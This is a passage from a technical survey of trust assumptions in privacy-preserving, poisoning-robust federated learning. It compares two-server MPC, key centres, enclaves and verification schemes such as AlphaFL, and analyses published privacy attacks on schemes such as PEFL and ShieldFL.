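Two servers that pool their shares can read every update without anyone else noticing. *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* describes the assumption that servers won't do this as possibly unrealistic in most use cases. He and colleagues suggest a large penalty for servers caught colluding with clients. A penalty deters collusion only if it is likely to be discovered, for instance through a whistleblower.

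A third server reduces traffic but makes collusion easier, since any two of the three are enough. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, prefer two servers partly because it is hard to ensure an honest majority among three or more.

If two servers each have a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of each other, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25%, compared with 5% for a single server that reads the updates. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 9.75%, and one is enough to falsify the result of a semi-honest protocol or to stop it. The gain in privacy also depends on the servers failing independently, and two servers that run the same software in the same company's cloud, or that answer to the same court, may well fail together.

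A server can also collude with clients. *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-server protocol in two versions. Both check for cheating servers, and one also stays secure if a server colludes with clients. With 10 clients and 100,000 parameters, protection against this collusion raised traffic from 0.79 GB to 32.29 GB and running time from 1.9 to 28.7 seconds, not counting preprocessing.

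Giving the shares to clients removes the need for a second server but increases the clients' traffic. For the 1.6 million parameters in RFLPA's tests, a client in a two-server protocol would upload 12.8 MB and a seed, compared with 82.5 MB in RFLPA, or about 500 MB if RFLPA used a secure modulus.

### Two-server systems in use

Organisations have run two-server systems at scale, though for simpler tasks than filtering updates. In 2020, Apple and Google added COVID-19 exposure alerts to their phones. According to their *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021), they designed the alerts so that neither they nor outsiders would learn whether a particular phone had shown one. Health authorities still needed statistics to adjust the alerts' settings.

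*Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) reports that the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, built the statistics system for COVID-19 exposure notifications with Apple, Google, the MITRE Corporation and the US National Cancer Institute. Phones used Prio to split their reports between servers. *ISRG Prio Services for Preserving Privacy in COVID-19 EN Apps* (Aas and Gran, 2021) states that ISRG ran one of the data processors. Apple and Google switched off exposure notifications on 18 September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*.

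Prio does not prevent two operators from comparing their shares, so the organisations themselves must keep the shares separate. ISRG is independent of the phone makers and, as a non-profit that sells no advertising, has little use for the reports. It also depends on its reputation, since browsers accept its certificates only as long as the browser makers trust it.

Rathee and colleagues also list Firefox telemetry, private DNS lookups and cryptocurrency wallets as deployed systems that distribute trust. They leave the application developer to set up the two servers, so the company that clients distrust chooses the organisation meant to act as a check on it.

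These systems are a good precedent for norm bounds, which Prio's proofs can check directly, but a weak one for Krum or FLAME. With those, an outside organisation would have to exchange gigabytes or terabytes with the developer in every training round, a much larger commitment than adding up short reports.

### Generating decryption keys

Some protocols encrypt the updates homomorphically instead of splitting them into shares, so someone has to create the decryption key without letting either server have it. In ShieldFL, a two-server scheme based on Paillier encryption, a key centre does this. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the centre generates one public key and one secret key, then splits the secret key into n + 1 pairs of shares. The two servers hold one share each from one pair, and each of the other pairs is divided between the first server and one client. PEFL, an earlier two-server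 scheme that other researchers have since broken, also has a key centre, as does the scheme Wu and colleagues propose to replace ShieldFL.

The key centre is more dangerous than a triple dealer. Both need access to a server's data to read an update, but leaked triples expose only the training rounds that used them, while the secret key decrypts every update encrypted under it, including recorded ones. An operator can reduce the risk by having the centre delete the key after setup, but clients can't check that it did.

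In *ESAFL* (2023), a scheme for a small number of organisations, a trusted party distributes the keys only at the start. The clients can replace this party by generating the keys together under MPC.

How hard this is depends on the type of encryption. A Paillier key contains the product of two secret primes, and generating such a product without anyone knowing the primes takes a heavy protocol. Encryption based on Ring-LWE (learning with errors over polynomial rings) makes it much easier. Given a public random polynomial a, each server picks a secret polynomial s and a small error e, and publishes b = −a·s + e. The sum of the two published values is

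b₁ + b₂ = −a·(s₁ + s₂) + (e₁ + e₂),

which is a valid public key for the secret s₁ + s₂, although neither server knows that secret. With typical parameters, each server sends about a megabyte, once. The keys for multiplying ciphertexts take more traffic, but the servers can generate them in advance too. Wu and colleagues' scheme uses polynomial rings, so its key centre is probably avoidable.

### Holding the root dataset

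FLTrust needs someone to train a reference update on clean data. In RFLPA this is the server, which holds about 200 examples. Gehlhar and colleagues let a trusted user train it, either a client or one of the MPC servers.

A corrupt data holder may not be able to read the updates, but it controls the filter. If the reference in the five-client example were (−1, −1) instead of (1, 1), the four honest clients would get a trust score of 0 and the attacker a score of 1. After rescaling, the filtered result would be (−1, −1), which was the attacker's goal. In a design with one server, controlling the filter adds little to the server's power, because the server sends out the global model and could send a bad one. It matters more if a client holds the data, because that client alone could defeat the filter.

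An honest holder of the root data can also choose unrepresentative examples by mistake. Mai and colleagues prove that training converges if the root data represent the clients' data, and cite experiments in which small differences did little harm. Collecting representative examples is harder if the operator has never seen the clients' data, and the usual reason for using federated learning is to keep the operator from seeing it.

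The RFLPA paper also suggests Krum, or a comparison with the global model, as a substitute. Switching to Krum barely changes RFLPA's traffic but gives clients more computing to do. Krum also requires most clients to be honest, so the protocol would have to trust a majority of clients instead of one holder.

### Showing everyone the same list

Jiang and colleagues point out that EIFFeL requires an honest public server to act as a bulletin board, which shows every client the same keys, complaints and proof summaries.

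EIFFeL tolerates m malicious clients and needs m + 1 shares to reconstruct a sum of updates. Suppose a dishonest bulletin board shows client A a list of valid updates that includes client i's, and shows client B the same list without it. A and B each add up their shares of the updates on the list they see. The m malicious clients hold shares of every update, so they can reconstruct both sums, using A's share of one and B's share of the other. The difference between the two sums is client i's update.

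Clients can replace the board with one more communication round in which each signs a hash of what it saw. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, a client continues only if at least 61 clients signed the same hash. Two different hashes can't both reach 61 signatures, because at least 22 clients would have to sign both, and at least two of those would be honest clients, who sign only once. The 61 signatures take about 4 KB. They are only as reliable as the signing keys, so the issuer of those keys takes over part of the board's role.

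### Trusting a chip

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that the owner of the machine cannot read. The chip signs a statement about which program is running inside, so clients can check that it is the agreed filter before sending it their encrypted updates. The enclave decrypts the updates, filters them and outputs only the average. Any filter runs at almost normal speed. If 32 clients each upload 11 million 32-bit parameters, the uploads total 1.4 GB, and there is no preprocessing.

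With enclaves, clients have to trust the chip and its maker, which controls the signing keys. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by observing timing, power use or shared memory. An attacker who breaks the enclave can read every update without the help of a second party, so this design comes closest to relying on a single trusted party. It also requires enclave hardware, and Joo and colleagues note that existing enclave-based systems for networks with intermediate servers need an enclave at each of those servers.

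An enclave could also work as a triple dealer. An attacker who broke the enclave would then still need one server's cooperation to read an update.

### Comparing the assumptions

| Trusted party | Where it appears | What it can do if corrupt | Replacement and its traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer of signing keys | RFLPA | let the server impersonate clients and read updates | clients generate keys; a few hundred bytes each, but registration must be honest |
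| Triple dealer | Camel | read updates with the help of one server | 180 GB to 17 TB between the servers, compared with 8 KB to 44 GB |
| Non-colluding servers | FLAME, ELSA, FLiPD | read all updates together | clients hold the shares; about 6 to 40 times the upload |
| Key centre | PEFL, ShieldFL | read updates from all rounds with one server's help | joint key generation; little traffic with Ring-LWE, much more work with Paillier |
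| Root dataset holder | FLTrust, RFLPA | steer the model | Krum; similar traffic in RFLPA, but an honest majority of clients |
| Bulletin board | EIFFeL | expose one update with the help of malicious clients | signed hashes; about 4 KB and one more round |
| Secure hardware | enclave-based systems | read all updates alone | any of the MPC protocols |

Most of these parties are less dangerous than a server that reads every update, because they either need an accomplice or can damage only the model. The enclave is an exception. The key centre is a borderline case because it needs only one accomplice to gain access to all training rounds.

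A protocol can also rely on several assumptions at once. RFLPA avoids a second server but needs an honest key issuer, good root data and a limit on the number of colluding clients, and each of these can fail separately. The protocol by He et al. makes fewer assumptions, requiring two servers that don't collude and a source of triples.

### Trusting hard problems

Additive sharing requires trust in people, but it doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard. A single share of a number is completely random, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing from it. He et al. prove privacy against such an attacker. The proof holds if the servers compute modulo a fixed number, but it doesn't support their suggestion to share updates as ordinary decimals without rounding. For example, if a client hides a number by adding a random value between −100 and 100, a share of 100.5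 can come from 1 but never from 0. A larger random range makes such leaks rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

The information-theoretic guarantee is easy to lose in practice. Joo and colleagues explain that their protocol keeps it only if the parties exchange truly random masks where the cloud server can't observe them, for example on storage devices distributed in advance. If the parties expand masks from short seeds, or send them over encrypted connections that the server can record, security depends on computational hardness. The same applies to every client that sends its shares over the internet, because an eavesdropper who records both shares and later breaks the encryption can add them to recover the client's update.

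Replacing a triple dealer with oblivious transfer has a similar effect, because oblivious transfer requires public-key cryptography. With a dealer, He and colleagues' servers rely on no hard problem beyond those behind their secure connections. Rathee and colleagues consider two non-colluding servers a somewhat weaker basis in theory than the discrete logarithm problem behind RoFL, but much more practical.

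The hard problem behind key exchange has to stay unbroken for as long as the updates are sensitive, because an attacker can store the messages and decrypt them once it is broken. Signatures and proofs only have to resist forgery until the training round ends.

Diffie–Hellman key exchange relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, but a large enough quantum computer could compute them with Shor's algorithm. An attacker who had stored RFLPA's messages could then decrypt the shares in them and reconstruct the updates. A quantum computer would not weaken secret sharing itself.

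Cryptographers designed ML-KEM, the US standard for post-quantum key exchange, to withstand quantum computers. It relies on lattice problems related to Ring-LWE, and nobody has proved that these are hard for quantum or ordinary computers. Homomorphic encryption based on Ring-LWE also relies on unproven hardness.

Switching to ML-KEM would be a precaution that requires little communication. With 300 clients, agreeing on pairwise keys would take each client roughly 160 KB, a small fraction of RFLPA's 82.5 MB. But the proofs in RoFL and ACORN rely on discrete logarithms, which ML-KEM cannot replace.

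## When a server cheats

Even if two servers never pool their shares, one of them can do a lot of damage by breaking the protocol on its own. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, note that a corrupt server can publish a result that does not match the updates, alter the filter's scores or decisions, and omit, re-weight or replace updates. When updates are secret-shared, a single subtraction can be enough to cause such damage.

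Suppose the filter in the five-client example has correctly removed the attacker, and two servers hold shares of the remaining sum, which is 4.0 for each parameter. With one decimal digit and the modulus 100, the sum is encoded as 40 and split into 77 for server A and 63 for server B. Server B subtracts 80 from its share and sends 83. The total is now 160, or 60 modulo 100, which represents −4.0. Dividing by four gives −1.0, the average the malicious client was trying to produce. Server B can do this without access to the updates or A's share, because subtracting 80 lowers any sum by 8.0. No filter can stop this change because it happens after filtering, and no norm bound limits its size.

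A server can also interfere with the selection. In the two-server Krum protocol of He and colleagues, the worker server chooses the clients' weights. If it gives the attacker a weight of 1 and every other client 0, the new model consists of the attacker's update. If it gives the 1 to another client instead, the model server opens that client's update rather than a sum, which can expose the client's data.

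Semi-honest protocols have no step that would detect a cheating server. The proof that He et al.'s output equals that of unprotected Krum assumes that both servers follow the protocol, and a false share looks like any other random number. Three servers with replicated sharing can at least compare their copies of the shares, which two servers with additive sharing cannot do because only one of them holds each share.

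ELSA protects the clients' privacy against a cheating server, but it does not ensure that the result is correct. Jiang and colleagues therefore call its protection against malicious parties incomplete. Their own two-server protocol, AlphaFL, is designed to guarantee a correct result as well.

### A tag on every share

AlphaFL uses the kind of tag described earlier for protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority. Each server holds a share of the secret key α and, for every shared value x, a share of the tag α·x. To open x, the servers exchange their shares of x. Each server then multiplies the opened value by its share of the key and subtracts the product from its share of the tag. The two results must add up to zero.

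The table shows the check for the value 6, shared as 81 and 25 modulo 100. In the last row, server B sends 26 instead of 25, so the opened value is 7.

| | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value x | 81 | 25 | 6 |
| Key α | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Tag α·x | 60 | 42 | 2 |
| Check, both honest | 60 − 9 · 6 = 6 | 42 − 8 · 6 = −6 | 0 |
| Check, B sends 26 | 60 − 9 · 7 = −3 | 42 − 8 · 7 = −14 | 83 |

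The sum is off by 17, which is the size of the change times the key. To hide the change, server B would have to add 17 to its result, but it knows only its own share of the key, 8. Both servers must commit to their results before revealing them. Otherwise B could wait for A's −3 and answer with 3, making the sum zero.

With a modulus of 100, the check can miss a false value. If B changes its share by 50, the check is off by 50 · α, which is zero modulo 100 whenever α is even, so B would go undetected half the time. AlphaFL adds 63 random bits to the shares of each 64-bit value and uses a 63-bit key, which reduces the chance that a false value passes to at most about 2⁻⁵⁷.

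Adding the shares of two tags gives shares of the sum's tag, and multiplication also preserves tags if the Beaver triples have them. The servers can check all opened values at once by combining them with random weights, which takes almost no traffic. They run this check before opening the average and abort without a result if it fails.

### Who makes the tags

The servers can't tag the shares they receive from a client, because a corrupt server could change its share first and get a valid tag for the false one. In AlphaFL's more efficient version, the client makes the tags. Both servers send the client their halves of the key, and the client sends back shares of its update and of the tags. The servers then test a random combination of the values and tags. The client can't predict the random weights, so a false tag has almost no chance of passing.

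Most of AlphaFL's traffic comes from this step. As in ELSA, the client shares each parameter as 32 separate bits. Each bit takes 8 bytes for a share and 16 for a share of its tag. Only one server needs to receive these, because the other derives its shares from a key it has in common with the client. The total is 768 bytes per parameter, or 48 MB for 62,000 parameters, which is what Jiang and colleagues measured.

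This version fails if a client colludes with a server, because the server then learns the whole key and can forge any tag. The second version keeps the key from the clients. Server A holds α_A and the share x_A, server B holds α_B and x_B, and the tag is

α·x = α_B·x_A + α_B·x_B + α_A·x.

The servers compute the first term together in advance, and server B computes the second alone. For the third, the client and server A run a protocol based on oblivious transfer that gives them shares of α_A·x without revealing either factor. With 100,000 parameters, this requires about 3.15 GB of communication per client, nearly 8,000 times the size of the update. Sending that much over a phone's 10 Mbit/s uplink would take about 42 minutes.

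Jiang and colleagues also examined the input protocol in MP-SPDZ, the program used for several of the earlier measurements. They found that a colluding client and server can work out the honest server's half of the key.

### Hiding the selection

ELSA's servers learn the result of each length check. If the bound depends on the clients' updates, an attacker who controls a server and some clients can send updates of various lengths, see which ones pass and narrow down the bound. AlphaFL keeps the results hidden. For each client, its servers hold shares of a bit s that is 1 if the update passes, and they must multiply every parameter x in the update by s.

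The servers prepare shares of a random number a, a random bit b and the product c = ab, then open e = x − a and f = s ⊕ b. If f is 0, s equals b and the product xs is c + e·b. If f is 1, s is the opposite of b and the product is e + a − c − e·b. For example, working modulo 100, let x = 6, a = 58 and b = 1, so c = 58 and e = 48. If the client passes, s is 1 and f is 0, so the servers get shares of 58 + 48 = 106, which is 6. If it fails, s is 0 and f is 1, so they get shares of 48 + 58 − 58 − 48 = 0. With 62,000 parameters, this takes 1 MB of communication, half as much as the usual method of converting the bit and then multiplying.

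The bound is a weak point. Jiang and colleagues use the average length of all updates, while RoFL and FLAME use the median. Suppose three honest updates have lengths of about 1.4 and two attackers send updates of lengths 100 and 12.7. The average is about 23, so the servers reject the update of length 100 but accept the one of length 12.7. The protocol as written is even weaker, because it averages the squared lengths and then squares the average. With one attacker among five clients, the squared lengths average 34, so the bound is about 1,157 and the attacker's squared length of 162 passes.

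### What AlphaFL takes to run

Jiang and colleagues ran all parties on one 48-core virtual machine with a simulated 10 Gbit/s network. Each cell gives the time and total traffic for one aggregation.

| Clients and parameters | ELSA | AlphaFL | AlphaFL, server may collude with clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100,000 | 1.42 s, 0.82 GB | 1.9 s, 0.79 GB | 28.7 s, 32.3 GB |
| 40 and 100,000 | 3.99 s, 3.29 GB | 7.15 s, 3.14 GB | 111 s, 129 GB |
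| 10 and 300,000 | 4.45 s, 2.47 GB | 5.58 s, 2.36 GB | 84.8 s, 96.9 GB |
| 40 and 300,000 | 12.2 s, 9.88 GB | 21.4 s, 9.43 GB | 338 s, 387 GB |

Without collusion, AlphaFL took 25% to 79% longer than ELSA, and the gap widened as the number of clients grew. Protection against collusion raised traffic about 40-fold at every size.

RoFL needs only one server and sends less data than AlphaFL, but takes much longer. With 4 clients and 62,000 parameters, AlphaFL took 0.58 seconds and sent 200 MB, while RoFL took 1,848 seconds and sent 68 MB. The size of this gap is uncertain because RoFL's measured times vary widely. For a model with 273,000 parameters, Jiang and colleagues measured 14,107 seconds and Kasyap and colleagues measured 2,229. RoFL's developers needed 157 seconds to compute a client's proofs for a model of nearly the same size. Even that would be about 50 times AlphaFL's 2.9 seconds.

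The AlphaFL figures all exclude preprocessing, which favours AlphaFL in the comparison with ELSA. ELSA's clients supply most of the random values, so its totals probably include them. To convert each client's 32 bits per parameter, AlphaFL's servers have to make random tagged bits, each of which takes a secure multiplication. In the FLTrust measurements, two malicious servers needed about 15 times as much traffic as two semi-honest ones, which suggests about 46 KB per tagged triple. For 10 clients with 100,000 parameters, the 32 million bits would then take roughly 1.5 TB, almost 2,000 times the 0.79 GB in the table. Clients could supply these bits instead, but only if they can be trusted not to collude with a server.

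### Letting clients check the result

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses more than two servers, of which fewer than half may be malicious, and has the clients verify the result. Each client publishes a homomorphic hash of its update, so multiplying the clients' hashes gives the hash of the sum of their updates. For example, suppose the hash of x is 2ˣ modulo 101, a simplified version. Two clients with the values 6 and 7 publish 64 and 27, whose product modulo 101 is 11, the hash of the correct sum, 13. If the servers report 14, whose hash is 22, the clients reject the result.

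MUDGUARD's filter sorts clients into clusters and returns a separate average to each cluster, so it doesn't need an honest majority of clients. Clients send only the sign of each parameter, which could undermine the hashes because a sign has only two possible values. If clients hash each sign separately with a fixed function, anyone can see which parameters moved in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues measured the servers' traffic per training round.

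| Model | Semi-honest servers | Malicious minority |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 16 MB, 0.4 s | 873 MB, 4.5 s |
| ResNet-18 | 35 MB, 1.3 s | 5,151 MB, 24 s |

For ResNet-18, protection against malicious servers increased traffic almost 150-fold. The absolute figures look too low for 100 clients, the default in the experiments. Comparing signs for all 4,950 pairs of clients produces about 54 billion hidden bits, which the servers must convert before adding them up. Even at one bit of traffic each, the conversion would take 6.8 GB.

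### Decrypting masked values

PRoVEFL, Kasyap and colleagues' framework, tolerates malicious servers as long as at least one is honest. The servers generate a joint Ring-LWE key, so they can decrypt a value only if all of them take part. They also generate a random number r that none of them knows and publish it in encrypted form. Each client uses the encrypted r to encrypt r·u in place of its update u.

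The servers compute the filter's distances or products under encryption, then jointly decrypt them. Every result is multiplied by the same factor r, which preserves their order, so the servers can sort and select without encryption. To prevent cheating, each client publishes a commitment gᵘ for every parameter u, where g is a public number. Honest servers compare the decrypted results with these commitments and refuse to continue if they don't match.

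Kasyap and colleagues report that PRoVEFL is up to 100 times faster than Prio and 10 times faster than ELSA for a check that only limits the size of each entry. With 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, a PRoVEFL server took 3.5 seconds, an ELSA server 31.4 and a Prio server 457.9. Krum requires much more work, with 13 GB of traffic for 100 clients and only 100,000 parameters. The traffic figures seem to leave out the commitments, because the total for 818,000 parameters is 16 MB, while one 32-byte commitment per parameter would take 26 MB.

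The masking hides very little. With FLTrust, the servers open the product of r, the client's update and the reference for each parameter. Suppose r is 37, the reference is (1, 1) and a client's update is (0.9, 1.1). The servers see (33.3, 40.7), which is the update multiplied by an unknown number, so they know its exact direction. Rescaling it to the length of the reference, as FLTrust does anyway, gives (0.90, 1.09). The gradient inversion attack described at the start recovers a training example by dividing one part of an update by another, so r cancels out.

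Krum and the trimmed mean reveal differences between clients in the same way, parameter by parameter. The privacy proof doesn't rule out this leak because it shows only that each masked value looks random on its own, and all of them use the same r.

A single client colluding with a server can remove the mask. If the client's value is 6 and the server sees 222, the two can compute r = 37 and unmask everyone else. Kasyap and colleagues propose adding a small random number to each masked value to prevent this. However, their check against the commitments requires the decrypted value to be exactly r times the true one, so a server that added such a number would fail the check.

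The commitments are an even bigger problem because anyone can recover the rounded parameters from them by guessing, as with BREA's. PRoVEFL as specified therefore exposes every update despite the masking.

### Aborting or finishing

AlphaFL, MUDGUARD and PRoVEFL all abort when a check fails. This property, called security with abort, prevents anyone from accepting a false result but doesn't guarantee that anyone gets a result. A corrupt server can stop every training round by sending one false share, disconnecting or falsely claiming that a check failed. In a two-server protocol, outsiders may not be able to tell which server is to blame.

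A server can also use an abort to learn a client's update. When two servers open a sum, the one that receives the other's share first can read the result and then abort. If the clients resend the same updates and the server claims that one client has gone offline, the second sum lacks that client's update, and the server can recover it by subtracting the second sum from the first. Clients should therefore not resend an update after an abort.

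Guaranteed output requires enough honest parties to finish the computation without the corrupt ones. With Shamir sharing, as in BREA, the parties can use the true shares to correct a false one. If one party may lie and no single party may learn the secret, correction requires four parties, because three could detect a false share but not tell which one it was.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (January 2026) uses the same ratio to keep training going when aggregators halt, in a network where messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. It requires more than three times as many aggregators as faulty ones, so it needs four to tolerate one.

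1. A public function of the round number assigns each client to one of the aggregators, which acts as its coordinator.
2. Each client adds noise and a mask to its update and sends it to the coordinator, along with encrypted shares of the mask for all aggregators.
3. The coordinator picks a fixed number of clients. The aggregators add up their shares of these clients' masks, and any three of the four sums are enough to unmask the total.
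4. The coordinators exchange their totals. Each waits for three, including its own, and computes a new model from them.
5. Clients accept a model only if it carries signatures from three aggregators, at least two of which must be honest.

If one aggregator halts, the round loses only the updates from its clients. In the next round the function reshuffles the clients, so the same ones are not left out every time. A corrupt coordinator can't unmask two sets of clients that differ by one member. Each set would need help from two honest aggregators, but there are only three, and each helps a coordinator only once per round.

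However, the protocol has no filter, because it assumes that clients don't send poisoned updates. Adding one would be difficult. Three shares are needed to recover a value, so the polynomials have degree 2. Squaring a difference, as Krum does, raises the degree to 4, so recovering the result would take five shares, but there are only four aggregators.

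## What the filter itself reveals

A server that follows the protocol can still learn about individual clients, because many protocols reveal intermediate results to reduce communication. The table lists what the protocols reveal besides the filtered result.

| Protocol | Opened values | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Krum on two servers (He and colleagues) | all pairwise distances, each client's weight | the worker server |
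| BREA, ByzSecAgg | all pairwise distances, the list of selected clients | the server; clients see only the list |
| RFLPA | each update's length and its dot product with the reference | the server; clients see the trust scores |
| ABBR | how much the filter shortens each long update | both servers |
| RoFL with a median bound | each update's length | the server |
| Prio, ELSA, EIFFeL | accept or reject | the servers or server |
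| Giskard | noisy counts | the root committee |
| AlphaFL, SLVR | nothing | nobody |

The filtered result can itself expose a client. In He and colleagues' protocol, the model server learns only the filtered result, but with Krum that result is one client's unchanged update. Multi-Krum avoids this exposure.

### From distances to equations

He and colleagues argue that the distances reveal little, because the same distance can come from a small difference in every parameter or a large difference in one. With a million parameters, two updates that differ by 0.001 in every parameter are as far apart as two that differ by 1 in a single parameter.

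A server that knows only the distances can work out which clients resemble each other, but not the updates themselves. BREA's server also receives the average of the selected updates, so it can compute how far each of them lies from that average. In the five-client example, the four honest updates lie 0.1, 0.14, 0.1 and 0 from their average, (1.0, 1.0), so the fourth must be (1.0, 1.0). An update is very unlikely to equal the average in a large model, but a server that colludes with clients doesn't need that coincidence to recover updates.

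Suppose the server knows the updates g₁ and g₂ of two colluding clients, and x is an honest client's update. The server sees the squared distances

D₁ = ‖x‖² − 2⟨x, g₁⟩ + ‖g₁‖² and D₂ = ‖x‖² − 2⟨x, g₂⟩ + ‖g₂‖².

Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown ‖x‖² and leaves

⟨x, g₂ − g₁⟩ = (D₁ − D₂ + ‖g₂‖² − ‖g₁‖²) / 2.

The server knows every term on the right-hand side, so this is a linear equation in the d parameters of x. Each additional colluder adds another equation, so k colluders yield k − 1 equations about every honest update in every training round, provided the colluders' updates differ enough that no equation is redundant.

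Three colluders can recover every honest update when the model has two parameters. Suppose they send (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an honest client sends (0.9, 1.1). The squared distances from the honest update to theirs are 2.02, 1.22 and 0.82. The first parameter is (2.02 − 1.22 + 1) / 2 = 0.9, and the second is (2.02 − 0.82 + 1) / 2 = 1.1.

None of the privacy proofs covers this attack. So and colleagues exclude collusion between server and clients in a footnote. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) also excludes it, and the server in that scheme sees both the distances between updates and mixtures of their nearest neighbours. He and colleagues' security model allows a server to collude with malicious clients but assumes that the servers have no incentive to do so. Their theorem about the worker server doesn't cover what colluders could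 tell it.

### How much the equations give away

For a model with 11 million parameters, ten colluders provide nine equations in 11 million unknowns. Ten 64-bit distances carry at most 640 bits, while the update takes about 27 MB at 20 bits per parameter. The server cannot reconstruct a whole update this way, so He and colleagues are right about large models if the goal is full reconstruction.

However, colluding clients can choose their updates so that the server learns particular parameters of the honest clients' updates. If one colluder sends only zeros and another sends zeros except for a 1 in one position, the server can use the distances to calculate the value in that position for every honest client. In a keyboard model, this can show which clients typed a particular word. The filter will probably reject at least one of the two updates, but by then the server has seen the distances.

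One equation can even reveal several parameters, because the parties compute with whole numbers. Suppose a colluder puts 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 in three positions where the honest client's rounded parameters are 7, 42 and 305. The dot product is 305,042,007, so the server can read all three parameters from its digits. A 64-bit distance can hold about six parameters of this size.

Repeated training rounds give the server more equations, but each round also produces a new update and therefore new unknowns. The server can still track a few parameters over time, for instance to find out when somebody starts using a word. To reconstruct a training example, however, it needs equations about an update that stays the same. A malicious server could get these by sending out the same model repeatedly, if the client always trains on its full dataset. For a 28 × 28 image of a digit, the division attack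 described at the start needs the 784 weights and one bias of a first-layer neuron, which takes 786 colluders in one round or ten colluders over 88 rounds. With six parameters per equation, ten colluders would need 15 rounds.

Trust scores leak information in a similar way, even without colluders. RFLPA's server knows the reference, so each dot product it decodes gives it a linear equation in the entries of that client's update. A malicious server can also choose a reference with a single non-zero entry and learn the value of that parameter in every client's update, relative to the update's length.

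Protocols that cut updates into pieces could leak much more. If ByzSecAgg's server saw a separate distance for each of 200 pieces, it would get 200 times as many equations. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues prevent this with their second round of secret sharing, and Mai and colleagues add up the partial dot products before the server sees them.

### How PEFL exposed every update

The two servers in PEFL, a service provider and a cloud platform, follow the protocol and do not collude. Clients encrypt their updates so that only the platform can decrypt them, and send them to the provider. The provider disguises the values before passing them on. Schneider, Suresh and Yalame (2024), in *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"*, showed that the platform can nevertheless recover every client's update. In each training round, the provider disguises the updates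 in three ways:

1. To find the median of a parameter, it adds the same random number r to every client's value.
2. To measure how well an update correlates with the medians, it multiplies the whole update by a random number p.
3. To compute the average, it adds a random number s to every entry of the update.

The platform can recover the update by combining the second and third disguises. Suppose the update is (0.9, 1.1), p is 5 and s is 3. The platform sees (4.5, 5.5) and (3.9, 4.1). The entries differ by 1.0 in the first vector and by 0.2 in the second, so p must be 1.0 / 0.2 = 5, and dividing (4.5, 5.5) by 5 gives the update.

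The platform could also register as a client. It would then know one update, from which it could work out r for each parameter and therefore everyone else's values. Using a different r for each client would prevent this, but the platform would then compute the wrong median.

Schneider and colleagues first published the attack in January 2023 and released it again in 2024 because later papers kept relying on PEFL, which had 206 citations by then. They name four papers that repeated PEFL's errors or adopted its constructions.

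### The 2025 analysis of two-server schemes

Wu and colleagues found a similar flaw in ShieldFL. To compare a client's update with the previous round's aggregate, the first server adds the same random vector to both, and the second server decrypts the results. Suppose the update is (0.6, 0.8), the aggregate (0.8, 0.6) and the random vector (50, 20). The second server sees (50.6, 20.8) and (50.8, 20.6), and subtracting them gives (−0.2, 0.2), the exact difference between the update and the aggregate. Every client downloads the same aggregate, so if one client passes it to the second server, that server can work out everyone's updates.

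ShieldFL could have used independent masks without any extra traffic. Wu and colleagues consider the shared random vector unavoidable because different vectors would make the result wrong, but the first server can correct for different masks. Suppose the two values are 6 and 7 and their masks are 58 and 91. The second server obtains 64 and 98 and returns their product, 6,272, encrypted. The first server has the masks and the encrypted 6 and 7, so it can subtract 6 · 91, 7 · 58 and 58 · 91 under encryption. This leaves 42, the correct product.

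Wu and colleagues instead propose a scheme in which the first server multiplies the updates under encryption and masks only the products. The server still sees two cosine similarities per client, one between the client's update and the previous aggregate and one between the client's update and a baseline. The baseline is the update least similar to the previous aggregate. Each cosine gives anyone who knows the other vector a linear equation for the client's update. A client colluding with the server knows the aggregate, and it can make its own update the baseline by pointing it away from the aggregate. The threat model allows a corrupt server and malicious clients, but the privacy proof treats the cosines as values the server may see.

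### Keeping the decision hidden

The servers can avoid these leaks by keeping the distances, scores and decisions secret-shared. They then have to sort under MPC and multiply every parameter of every update by a hidden 0 or 1.

For Multi-Krum with 32 clients and 11 million parameters, the sorting adds the roughly 210 communication rounds counted earlier. With two servers, the multiplications take about 1 TB of preprocessing, as much as hiding ABBR's scaling factors would. AlphaFL's hidden selection halves the traffic of this step. Three servers with replicated sharing send only 264 MB in total, regardless of the number of clients, because each parameter of the result is an inner product of 32 hidden bits and 32 hidden values, for which each server sends one number.

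Hiding the filter's decisions also prevents the operator from identifying clients that repeatedly send poisoned updates and excluding them from later rounds.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2024) assume in *PriRoAgg* that the server may collude with clients. Their protocol reveals totals over all clients but nothing about any single one. For example, a filter that only checks whether most clients want to raise or lower a parameter needs just the total of the signs. Colluders can subtract their own signs, but what remains is still a total over all honest clients. Krum needs a score for each client, so a protocol of this kind would have to keep those scores hidden.

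### Adding noise to the opened values

The servers could also add random noise to the values before revealing them. In differential privacy, the noise is proportional to the largest change that one client can cause, divided by the privacy parameter ε. Giskard's noisy counts work well in large networks because one party changes a count of thousands by at most one.

Individual clients' scores are much harder to protect. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so a client can change its own by up to 2. With ε = 10 per round, which is already a weak guarantee, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 0.28. If the per-round budgets simply add up, 100 training rounds use a total ε of 1,000.

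For Krum, differential privacy noise would be larger than the squared distances it is added to. With 32 clients and updates of norm at most M, one client affects 31 squared distances, each by up to 4M². At ε = 10 the noise has a standard deviation of about 17.5M², more than four times the largest possible squared distance. Mai and colleagues also expect that protecting cosine similarities with differential privacy may make the filter less useful, and they leave the problem open.

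### Why noise from the clients blunts the filter

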